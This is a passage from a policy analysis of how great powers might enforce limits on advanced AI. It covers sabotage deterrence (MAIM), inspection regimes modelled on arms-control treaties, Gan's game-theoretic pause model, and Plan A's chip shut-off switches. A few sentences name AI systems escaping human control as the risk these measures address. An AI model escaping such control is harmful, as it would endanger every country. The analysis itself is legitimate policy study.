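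Harsher attacks are more likely to work, but governments are less likely to order them. If China were 80% likely to order a cyberattack with a 20% chance of success, and 20% likely to order a missile strike with an 80% chance, the overall chance of a successful attack, c·s, would be 16% in both cases. China could try the cyberattack first and the missiles later, as an escalation ladder is meant to allow, but each failed attempt would use up part of the response window.

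Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect the milder methods, hacking and covert sabotage, to become less effective. AI systems may become very good at finding and fixing software flaws, and better surveillance would make it harder to get a saboteur into a data centre. If both methods stopped working, MAIM would depend on missiles alone.

### Attacking data centres in a nuclear-armed state

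Mazarr and the other RAND critics do not think missiles would be enough unless they carried nuclear warheads. The United States and China each have hundreds of AI-related targets, and neither could hit all of the other's with conventional weapons. Delaney's list of possible Chinese measures therefore also includes smaller nuclear weapons aimed at AI infrastructure and nuclear explosions high above the United States. The electromagnetic pulse from a few such explosions could ruin power grids and electronics across the country and set AI back by years. It would also cut off electricity to hospitals and water systems, and the United States could still retaliate with its nuclear submarines.

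Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless, but they do not rule it out. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles removed, and a government might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues consider this most likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. A war over Taiwan would also make an attack easier to contemplate, because the two countries would already be fighting.

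A strike could easily rest on a mistake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a government that wrongly believes a rival is training its most advanced model at a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work. The government fires missiles at the data centre to uphold deterrence. The rival sees an unprovoked attack on its territory and has to decide within hours, or less, how to respond.

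MAIM also works only if both governments already believe in it. A leader who thinks superintelligence is science fiction will not expect anybody to attack a data centre, so the threat will not deter them and the first attack might come as a surprise.

The United States could reduce the danger by convincing its rivals that it would not abuse a decisive advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) finds this very difficult if rivals are sure that the advantage is coming and that Washington means to use it against them. If they doubt both, which seems more realistic, credible restraint might be enough to keep them from starting a preventive war. Delaney suggests writing a rule into American AI models that forbids them to help overthrow foreign governments or to help build new models without the same rule, but the United States may not want to limit itself in this way.

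Such assurances would make war less likely by making rivals less afraid. But that fear also makes the threat of sabotage believable, so the assurances would weaken MAIM as a way of limiting AI.

### What the violator stands to lose and gain

The most damaging criticism concerns L. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr observe that a state that obeys the threat gives up its AI project, and a state that defies it and is caught loses the same project. A state that is stopped therefore loses little more than the money and time it spent on the attempt. If that loss is a tenth of the gain from success, the chance of being stopped would have to exceed 91% for the threat to deter, and d, c and s would each have to be about 97%. The arguments over detection, will and capability don't support figures that high.

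A rival can raise L by threatening to attack more than the project, such as power stations or military bases. Specialists call this deterrence by punishment, whereas deterrence by denial only makes the forbidden act fail. Abecassis warns that punishment is much more likely than denial to lead to uncontrolled escalation. A MAIM threat strong enough to deter would therefore be very dangerous, while a fairly safe one would be too weak.

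The gain may also be enormous. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes the winner as able to dominate everyone else, which is supposed to explain why rivals would risk a war to prevent it. But the prospect of such dominance also gives each government a huge incentive to try to win. If superintelligence is worth less than that, G is smaller, and so is the rival's reason to attack.

Leaders do not simply multiply probabilities by payoffs, and Abecassis thinks caution might favour MAIM. A government might not want to risk losing a vast investment even when the odds were in its favour. But fear could lead it to take that risk if it believed its rival was about to win. The test above treats holding back as safe, but a government that expects to be overtaken will weigh the risk of sabotage against the danger of coming second.

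Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state. Threats tied to the most dangerous methods would push developers towards safer ones. A state that insisted on racing would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions to other states. They do not believe any state would keep racing if it expected these consequences. This claim is more modest than the name MAIM suggests. Such sabotage might delay a rival, but a country would be unwise to count on it to keep that rival below a fixed limit.

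### Deterrence and cooperation

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer an agreement but do not reject deterrence. They begin with a standard model of an AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 4 points if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other races. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other country does.

They doubt these scores because rivals can steal the leader's models or sabotage its work, so the leader may never get far enough ahead to dominate, and because haste makes a disaster more likely for everyone. They therefore lower the score for racing alone to 3 and the score when both race to 1, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But on their own figures, racing is never worse than holding back and is better when the other country races, so a distrustful government would still race.

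If a slightly stronger threat of sabotage brought the score for racing alone below 3, each country would do better to hold back as long as the other did. MAIM may therefore work best between governments that see little to gain from winning. Those governments would still need some assurance that the other side is holding back, which an agreement with inspections could provide.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect deterrence to eventually stop working, because better chips and algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given model, and developers will one day not need data centres large enough to make good targets. Each side would also want AI systems that were good at outwitting and attacking the other, and training systems for that purpose might make them harder to control. But a few years' delay would give researchers time to make AI safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot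 say whether the risk of nuclear war would be higher under deterrence or in an open race. Agreements could include penalties large enough to make reckless development unprofitable, but it is unclear who would impose them on a great power.

Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as the route to such an agreement. They argue that wary rivals will not accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop violations, and that the threat of sabotage gives them a reason to allow inspections. This is plausible, since governments seldom open secret facilities out of goodwill. Their argument also implies that MAIM would have to survive its most dangerous period, when neither side could see much of what the other was doing, before it became safer.

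RAND researchers have proposed nearly the opposite. Mazarr wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while both invest in intelligence, in their own AI and in defences against its misuse. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would justify an attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make American AI resilient enough to survive a conflict, as the superpowers did with their nuclear forces.

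These proposals may well make war less likely, but they would not limit AI. A data centre that can survive an attack can also survive an attempt to enforce a limit, and dispersing a project reduces both d and s. Frelinger and Mueller say that one of their aims is to avoid disrupting American technological progress.

Official statements do not suggest that Washington accepts mutual vulnerability. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that can match people at most tasks. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting in September 2026 that the United States would stay ahead of China. They see less evidence that China is trying to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the American project is the more likely target,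 and MAIM depends most on convincing the United States.

### Whose limit sabotage enforces

Even if MAIM worked perfectly, it would stop only what a rival found intolerable, which might not match what a treaty prohibited. China might ignore an American training run ten times larger than a treaty allowed if it had a similar model of its own. It might also attack a project within the treaty's limit if the AI systems there had begun to do their own research. What a rival finds intolerable also changes with the balance of power, since a country that is falling behind has reason to set a stricter limit and may stop caring about it after catching up.

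Two rivals could agree to use a treaty's threshold as their red line. Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty is an attempt at something like this. Scher and colleagues explain in their notes that the article's threat of force has to work even on governments that wrongly expect to benefit from superintelligence. The article also sets conditions for ending an attack. Under MAIM alone, the saboteur decides what to prevent and when to stop. It could keep attacking after its rival had returned to the agreed limit, just to get ahead.

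A state with a weak AI industry can still enforce its red line if it is good at sabotage. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason to attack than China, because Russia has little hope of keeping up by other means. Hendrycks and Khoja think that such a country might even prefer open war if it could not disrupt its rivals' projects or steal their models. An understanding between the United States and China would therefore not be enough to keep the peace.

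Most countries can neither build superintelligence nor sabotage it. Brazil or Kenya would suffer as much as anyone if an American or Chinese system escaped human control, but their threats would deter nobody. Under MAIM they would have no part in setting the red lines and no way to object if the two great powers decided to tolerate each other's projects. They could still be targets, since the United States would be much more willing to attack a data centre in a state without nuclear weapons than one in China. A dependent state would therefore face a credible threat of sabotage without being able to make one in return.

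## Mutual inspection backed by the threat to resume development

Two rivals can also punish cheating without an attack, by resuming AI development. If China found that the United States had secretly broken an AI limit, it could go back to training large models. Like sabotage, this would need no council vote. For the threat to work, each country must be able to see what the other is doing, and each must prefer an agreement that both honor over a race.

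An agreement is self-enforcing if each party keeps it because breaking it would leave that party worse off. The economist Scott Barrett applied this idea to environmental treaties in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). He argued that because no world government can make states join a treaty or obey it, the terms have to make joining and obeying worthwhile. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside it, so a country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers. Barrett also pointed out that punishing a violator often hurts the states punishing it. This tempts them to forgive the violation, and a government that expects forgiveness has little reason to comply.

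### What happens after detection

Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that an AI agreement does not need trust if cheating is easy enough to detect and has serious enough consequences for the cheater. Inspectors can help detect cheating, but the consequences have to come from something else.

Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, studied this problem for RAND in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960). He presented it to a wider public in a January 1961 article, "After Detection—What?" The debate at the time was about how to detect secret nuclear tests, but Iklé argued that even excellent inspectors will not deter a government that thinks it can discourage, circumvent or absorb the response to a violation. He expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly, and he thought economic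 sanctions would impress cautious violators more than adventurous ones.

As Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, Iklé called a military response "restorative" if it only put the injured country back where it would have been without the agreement, for example by resuming its own tests. He thought this a weak deterrent, because a violator would win if it escaped detection and be no worse off than before signing if it was caught ("heads you lose, tails we're even"). He preferred punitive responses, such as a bigger arms build-up than the violator would otherwise have faced. But these require the injured country both to spend more on defence and to risk a faster arms race.

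Iklé's cheat is "even" only in comparison with having no agreement. A government that gets caught also loses whatever the agreement was worth to it. Let C be the value of an agreement that both sides keep, R the value of an open race, and T the value of racing while the other side holds back. If the other side always resumes when it catches a cheat in time, and q is the chance of that, cheating is worth qR + (1 − q)T on average. Complying is better when

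q > (T − C) / (T − R)

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start by scoring racing alone at 4, mutual restraint at 3 and a mutual race at 2. With those scores, the chance of catching a cheat would have to exceed 50% to deter cheating. If both governments thought a race dangerous enough to score only 1, a 33% chance would be enough. If they thought a race almost as good as restraint, at 2.9, it would take 91%. The threat to resume development is therefore much stronger between governments that dread a race than between those that like their chances in one.

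### The INF Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union first relied on extensive mutual inspection in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The treaty banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles.

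Inspectors checked each side's declared stocks, watched the missiles being destroyed and returned at short notice to look for any that remained. By FAS's count, American teams carried out 452 inspections and escorted 270 foreign teams around American sites within about ten years. Each country also stationed inspectors permanently outside one of the other's factories. According to the National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*, the Americans chose a plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, because it had assembled the banned SS-20 and now assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked very similar. Soviet inspectors watched a rocket motor factory in Utah.

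The treaty had no end date, but its inspections stopped in 2001, after the agreed 13 years. American intelligence later concluded that Russia had begun flight-testing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2008. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. American officials said Russia tested the 9M729 over long distances from a fixed launcher and over short distances from a mobile one, so that neither test looked like a violation on its own.

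The Obama administration raised the matter with Russia from 2013 onwards, and Russia repeatedly denied any violation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The United States called a meeting of the treaty's dispute commission in October 2016, without success. Russia made its own accusations, mainly that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019, left the treaty in August, and tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days later.

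By then more than five years had passed since the first complaint, and Russia had deployed several battalions of the new missile. The penalty did Russia little harm, because it could now openly keep what it had built in secret. This was close to what Iklé had feared. The United States could wait safely because its ships and aircraft could reach the same targets and a few dozen Russian missiles did not change the balance of power. Five years of argument would be too dangerous for a country that suspected a rival of secretly training a much stronger AI system.

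An earlier dispute ended better. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* examines this violation and three others. The United States stayed in the treaty but refused to sign a new one on long-range nuclear weapons until the radar was gone. This gave Washington leverage because the Soviet government wanted the new treaty, but it still took six years, until 1989, for the Soviets to admit the violation and agree to dismantle the radar.

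### START and New START

The two countries signed the new treaty, START, in 1991, and it expired in 2009. American teams made more than 600 inspections under it, and Russian teams more than 400. The United States complained that Russia's covers on some warheads made them hard to count, but neither side left the treaty.

New START took effect in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. It allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads, which stayed under covers that hid their design. The two countries made 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about the movement and status of their weapons.

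The inspections stopped for the pandemic in March 2020 and never resumed. After Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the United States retaliated by withholding its own data and notifications, but it did not deploy more warheads. Russia did not resume participation, but it did not go far past the limits. FAS's *The Aftermath* quotes an official American report that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have exceeded it slightly at times. Each country knew that the other could quickly load more warheads onto its existing missiles, which may have kept both near the limit, though Russia was also occupied with an expensive war.

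New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century, according to AP's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty* (2026). Russia had offered to keep the main limits for another year, without inspections. President Trump called this a good idea, but the United States had not replied when the treaty expired, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Washington wanted a broader treaty that included China. A few days later, Russia said it would respect the limits for as long as the United States did, according to Wolf (2026). Because no treaty or inspectors back this promise, it depends entirely on the threat to resume.

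Six months after the expiry, the two governments were still not holding arms control talks, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). On November 19, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement included no steps towards limits, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

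AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that China has less reason to accept limits because its nuclear arsenal is much smaller. Trump said on the day of the summit that when he asks China to stop building, China asks whether he will give up 2,000 weapons. China might raise the same objection to an AI agreement that froze its shortage of advanced chips.

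### Why inspection is hard to accept

The INF and New START inspections were exceptions, because most arms races have gone on without any agreement. Both sides would have saved money by agreeing to stay equally armed at a lower level. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why they didn't, because a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect. But inspectors also see other things. For example, a visit to check that a base contains no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base.

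In their model, inspections have to be intrusive enough to deter cheating but reveal so little else that the inspecting state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. No agreement is possible if even the least intrusive inspection that deters cheating reveals too much. If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Near-perfect inspection would give a cheat no head start, and both sides would save the cost of arming.

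Coe and Vaynman find the pattern in three very different periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, where ordinary spies could count them. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections, because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military planes. Britain refused such inspections, partly because they would have exposed how little war material it had and led France to doubt its promise of protection.

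Iraq was in a similar position after 1991. Coe and Vaynman argue that it obstructed inspectors mainly because the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The security service that had hidden Iraq's weapons also guarded Saddam, so inspectors who investigated it properly would have learned how to reach him.

The INF negotiations show that better methods can solve the problem. From 1980 to 1983 the United States proposed inspections of any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal, since Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and other secrets. In the second round, the United States suggested permanent monitoring at a single factory, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. By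 then, Soviet leaders had also decided that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it. According to New Books Network's summary, Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) similarly argues that political upheaval at home can make arms control between enemies possible.

Secrecy is probably not the whole explanation, since China's reluctance to limit its nuclear weapons seems to have more to do with the number of weapons than with inspections. But the trade-off between inspection and secrecy is likely to be severe for AI. Inspectors need to know what the chips are computing, which is what a company or an army wants to hide. An inspector might learn a training method worth months of research, or get a good idea of where to sabotage the building.

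### What inspectors could check in an AI data centre

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, first propose that inspectors visit every declared data centre, count its chips and install cameras to make sure that nobody removes any. This needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because few factories make the chips and a violator could split a training run between many small sites.

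Inspectors would then have to check what the chips are used for. A data centre could keep a log of its jobs, and inspectors could rerun a sample on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. The aim is to show that the unexplained computing time is too little for a forbidden run. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s, each working at 40% of its peak speed. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take up about 10% of the site's computing time for a month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 90% to rule one out. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to account for more than 99%.

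Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways of checking that work largely independently of one another.

| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Each chip keeps a protected record of its work | A rival may not trust the manufacturer, and insecure older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared job | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
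| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how hard the chips worked, and trusted computers rerun part of the declared work | Some technical problems have no solution yet |
| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations confidentially | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for contradictions | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other states may find the evidence hard to check |

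Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, and think states could eventually build all six methods. But in 2025 many of the devices had not been built or stress-tested, and Baker and colleagues expected violators to be able to get around the three technical methods until research had advanced a good deal. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the great majority of their methods needed years of work. One of the quicker options is a secure processor beside each AI chip that checks what the chip is doing. They thought engineers could design and test a version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Another quicker option is to slow the connections between small groups of chips, so that the chips can still answer users' questions but cannot efficiently train a large model together.

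The six methods are meant to detect violations that use thousands of chips for several months. A treaty as strict as MIRI's draft would need finer checks, because a smaller cluster could exceed its limit.

Scher and Thiergart are hopeful because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. But by Coe and Vaynman's argument, access is what governments are least willing to give. AI does not yet have a proven equivalent of the sensor at Votkinsk, so two countries that wanted an agreement today would have to use methods that expose a lot, unless they relied on employees and spies.

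### Gan's model of a pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the economist Li Gan calculates how much inspection is needed for the threat to resume development to work. The paper considers a leading country and a follower six months behind it that agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. Either could secretly keep improving its AI, but if the other finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and the race resumes.

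Gan gives each country the same payoffs. Survival is worth 1, and controlling the outcome of the AI race is worth another 4, which the two countries share equally unless one breaks out alone. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. Development lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

- If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.
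- A country that advances alone gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.
- If both race, each gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.
- A country that waits while the other advances gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Without inspections, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1.0. If inspections reveal a secret advance, the other country gets 1.0 by restarting development and 0.6 by waiting, so its threat to restart is credible.

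By the formula above, the chance of catching a cheat within the response window, before the secret advance becomes decisive, has to be at least (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. If inspectors uncover an ongoing violation at an average rate of m findings a month, their chance of finding it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32% when mw is about 0.383. Gan assumes that the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.383 / 12, or about 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, inspectors would take about 31 months on average to uncover a violation.

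Each country also has to gain more from cooperation than it loses to inspections. Cooperation is worth 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 more than a race, and Gan sets the loss from inspections at 27 times m for each country. Neither will accept more than 1.5 / 27, or 0.056, findings a month. The agreement is possible at the start because it needs only 0.032, but inspections at that rate already use up more than half of each country's gain.

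A one-in-three chance of catching a cheat within a year does not seem very demanding, and spies and whistleblowers together might achieve it. But a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. To cut that to 10%, the countries would need 0.192 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for.

### Why the response window shrinks

The same calculation gives the shortest window, w, with which an agreement can survive. At the highest level of inspection the countries will pay for, w must be at least 0.383 / 0.056, or 6.89 months using unrounded figures.

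Neither country's AI improves during the pause, but Gan assumes that both keep adding chips, doubling their computing power every six months. A follower that starts cheating after 18 months therefore has eight times its initial computing power. In the model, quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of research, but the follower still needs less time to reach the same frozen target. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after a year and 7.10 after 18 months. At month 18.9 it reaches 6.89 months, and the burden of the inspections needed to deter cheating then outweighs the benefit of the agreement. After two years, the catch-up time is 5.74 months.

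An outside observer might notice nothing wrong, because the gap between the two countries' models would be the same as on the first day. Gan compares the result with Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040. In the main example, the agreement would fail less than a third of the way through those five years.

Cooperation remains possible for longer, until month 31.8, if inspections cost half as much. It remains possible until month 25.5 if both countries commit to the same safety research as well as pausing, because the research makes the pause safer and so more valuable. It stops being possible sooner, at month 10.9, if the injured country needs two months to restart its programme, or if computing power doubles every three months. In the model, an agreement that also stopped the growth of computing power would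 keep the window for cooperation from shrinking, but in reality better algorithms could still shorten it.

### Why closely matched rivals are harder to bind

A follower that mostly learns from the leader has less to copy as it catches up, so its progress slows. In Gan's main example, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's ideas, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. A follower with more chips can do its own research and does not slow down in the same way.

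| Case | Response window at the start | Cooperation possible until |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 12 months | Month 18.9 |
| Follower gets 41% of its initial progress from the leader | 7.6 months | Month 2.5 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | 4.4 months | Never |
| Equal countries, where a 12-month lead is decisive | 12 months | Month 12.4 |
| Equal countries, where a 6-month lead is decisive | 6 months | Never |

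Deterring a follower with as much computing power as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much inspection as deterring the follower in the main example. If inspections cost half as much, the shortest workable window would fall to 3.45 months, and an agreement with that follower could at least begin. Between countries with equally good AI, a secret advance immediately puts the country that cheats ahead, so the outcome depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive.

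Cooperation is also harder to sustain when the two sides have unequal prospects. If both expected the leader to get 55% of the control in a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating and be more tempted to cheat. Cooperation would then be possible only until month 10.8.

China lags further behind the United States in chips than in models, and restricting its supply of chips would lengthen the window. Gan estimates that cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter adds about a month and a half, and that halving the flow of ideas from the leader adds nearly three months. Inspectors who leaked the leader's methods would shorten the window. Gan counts only the resources that inspections consume, so the harm to security that Coe and Vaynman describe would be additional.

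### How much the model can show

Gan calls the payoffs illustrative and says no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The more general result, that a growing stock of chips shortens the time to respond, does not depend on those values.

The model also assumes that every finding is true and public. In the INF dispute, by contrast, Russia denied the American accusation and made its own. A false alarm could start a race between two countries that had both complied. If there were a 1% chance of a false alarm each month and governments always acted on it, the agreement would have about a 17% chance of collapsing by mistake before month 18.9.

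Gan also treats overtaking the paused leader as decisive. But in the model's simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still be the first to build AI that surpasses the best human experts. The game therefore describes the situation correctly only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps as a military advantage.

Even when all the conditions are met, racing remains an equilibrium, because a government that expects the other to race does best by racing too, and inspections do not change that. The model shows when an agreement could hold, but not whether two suspicious governments would reach one.

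The threat to resume may also lack credibility if AI is very dangerous. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, restarting is better than waiting only if the chance of catastrophe in a race is below about 53%. Above that, a government that caught its rival cheating would do better to tolerate it, and the rival would know this. When Gan assumes much higher risks, with an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, the threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research, and cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Governments moderately afraid of a race would find an agreement attractive and could still make a credible threat, but governments as worried as MIRI would like them to be might not be able to.

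### The cost to other states

Sanctions mainly hurt the violator and its trading partners, but a resumed race endangers everyone. Gan's model has only two countries, but its numbers can be applied to a third that values survival at 1 and has no prospect of controlling advanced AI. Leaving costs aside, that country gets 0.9 if both powers pause, 0.8 if one cheats and the other waits, and 0.6 if the other resumes development too. Once one power has cheated, the third country is therefore better off if the other does not retaliate.

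Countries such as Brazil or Kenya need the United States and China to threaten to retaliate by resuming development, because without that threat both powers would race from the beginning. But if one power cheated, these countries would want the other not to carry out the threat. If other governments pressed the injured power to hold back, and it had a record of listening to them, the threat would deter less.

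Europe was in a similar position when the INF Treaty ended. The banned missiles could reach European cities from Russia but not most of the United States. NATO governments agreed that Russia had broken the treaty, but Germany urged Washington to allow more time before leaving it. The American withdrawal punished Russia by removing a limit that had protected Europeans.

A milder penalty might reduce the danger. The injured country could train one model as large as the forbidden one and then stop, much as the United States withheld data in 2023 without deploying more warheads. Other states would probably prefer this to an open race. But it would still add a second dangerous model, and the milder penalty would deter violations less. Switches that let one country remotely shut down another's chips could stop the forbidden training run without starting a second one.

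## Shut-off switches and data centres within a rival's reach

A resumed AI race endangers countries that had no part in the violation. Some proposals would avoid this by giving each great power a way to shut down the other's chips. If the United States broke an AI limit, China could then stop American data centres without bombing them or training a dangerous model of its own.

The most detailed of these proposals is Plan A, from *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China stop AI from rapidly improving itself, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, defended it that month in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

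### How Plan A would track the chips

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that tracking would start with the few companies that design and make AI chips. The two governments would order them to sell only to licensed customers, and each would send auditors to check where the chips went.

They would then look for the chips already in use. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and they would find most of the others through sales records from firms such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that this search would find 98.5% of existing chips. By Epoch AI's count of frontier chips, the missing 1.5% would be about 300,000, less than a third of Koopmanschap and Barten's guess.

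All the chips would go into licensed data centres that the other country could inspect. Companies would also have to publish their research as they did it, including logs from the research computers, though conversations with customers would stay private. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly audits because a company could cheat between visits, or pass off dangerous training as harmless safety research. A rival company would be better than a government auditor at spotting the deception, and more eager to report it.

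Kokotajlo's team also estimated what a hidden project could achieve, using the example of a secret Chinese data centre under a hydroelectric power station. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one of the scenario's authors estimated that such a project would have at most about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading labs had before the deal, and gave it about a 10% chance of secretly building AI better than top human experts before 2040.

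Kokotajlo argues that if such a small project could reach superintelligence in two years, the big data centres could do it in months, so having no deal would be even more dangerous. That is a good argument for a deal, but a country that complied would still be at risk from one that cheated.

### Two ways to disable a rival's data centres

Plan A lets both countries keep building data centres, because more computing power would help the economy and could make AI safer. But if the deal collapsed, they would resume the race with far more chips than they had at the start, the same problem Gan found in Plan A's pause. So under the plan, each country would be able to destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal. Kokotajlo's team calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

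One method is to build a shut-off switch into new chips. New American chips would need a code from China at regular intervals to keep working, and new Chinese chips would need a code from the United States. If China stopped sending codes, the new American data centres would shut down.

The other method is to build the data centres where the rival's army can reach them. The United States would put its new ones in Mongolia, which borders China, and China would put its new ones in Canada. If the deal broke down, each army could seize the other country's data centres. Kokotajlo expects that the staff would wreck the chips before the soldiers arrived, which would work as well. Seizing the data centres would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at those in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington. Plan A includes both methods because a switch might have a hidden flaw, while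 troops are harder to fool.

The permanent switches that Scher and colleagues suggest in their notes on withdrawal would be simpler and would let China stop a forbidden run in Nevada without an American vote.

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, which extends MAIM, instead proposes collective off-switches and an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. The organization would at first make decisions much as the European Coal and Steel Community did, which put French and German coal and steel under a common authority in 1952. A collective switch would be harder for any one government to abuse. But a great power would probably demand a veto over its use, and could then protect itself as it can in the Security Council.

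### Hostages as a guarantee

Rulers once guaranteed treaties by handing over family members as hostages. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described nuclear deterrence as a modern version of this practice, since each side's population is at the other's mercy. Oliver Williamson applied the idea to business in his 1983 paper "Credible Commitments". A supplier may be reluctant to build a specialised factory for one customer, but the customer can make its commitment more believable by putting up something it will lose if it cancels.

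Williamson also saw that the holder might be tempted to keep the hostage. He advised a king who loved his two daughters equally to offer the ugly one. A hostage works best when the giver values it highly and the holder has no use for it. American chips that stop working without a Chinese code are good hostages, because China would gain nothing by disabling them except the damage to the United States. A working data centre in Mongolia is a worse one because China could use the chips itself, so it is important that the staff can wreck them before that happens.

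Holding hostages does not always make a ruler keep his promises. In 1526 Francis I of France, a prisoner of the emperor Charles V, won his release by promising to give up Burgundy and sending two of his sons to Spain in his place. He broke the promise within months. Charles kept the boys for four years but in the end accepted a ransom instead of Burgundy.

Compute hostages would still address MAIM's most serious weakness, which is that a state caught defying the threat loses little besides the forbidden project. Under Plan A, it would also lose the data centres that its hospitals, banks and factories were using lawfully.

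China could impose that loss on the United States without a Security Council resolution, help from other countries or an attack on American soil. Sanctions cannot do this because outsiders control too little of what the United States needs. Plan A would give China control of something valuable, but only if the United States agreed to hand it over.

### Whether the switches can be built and trusted

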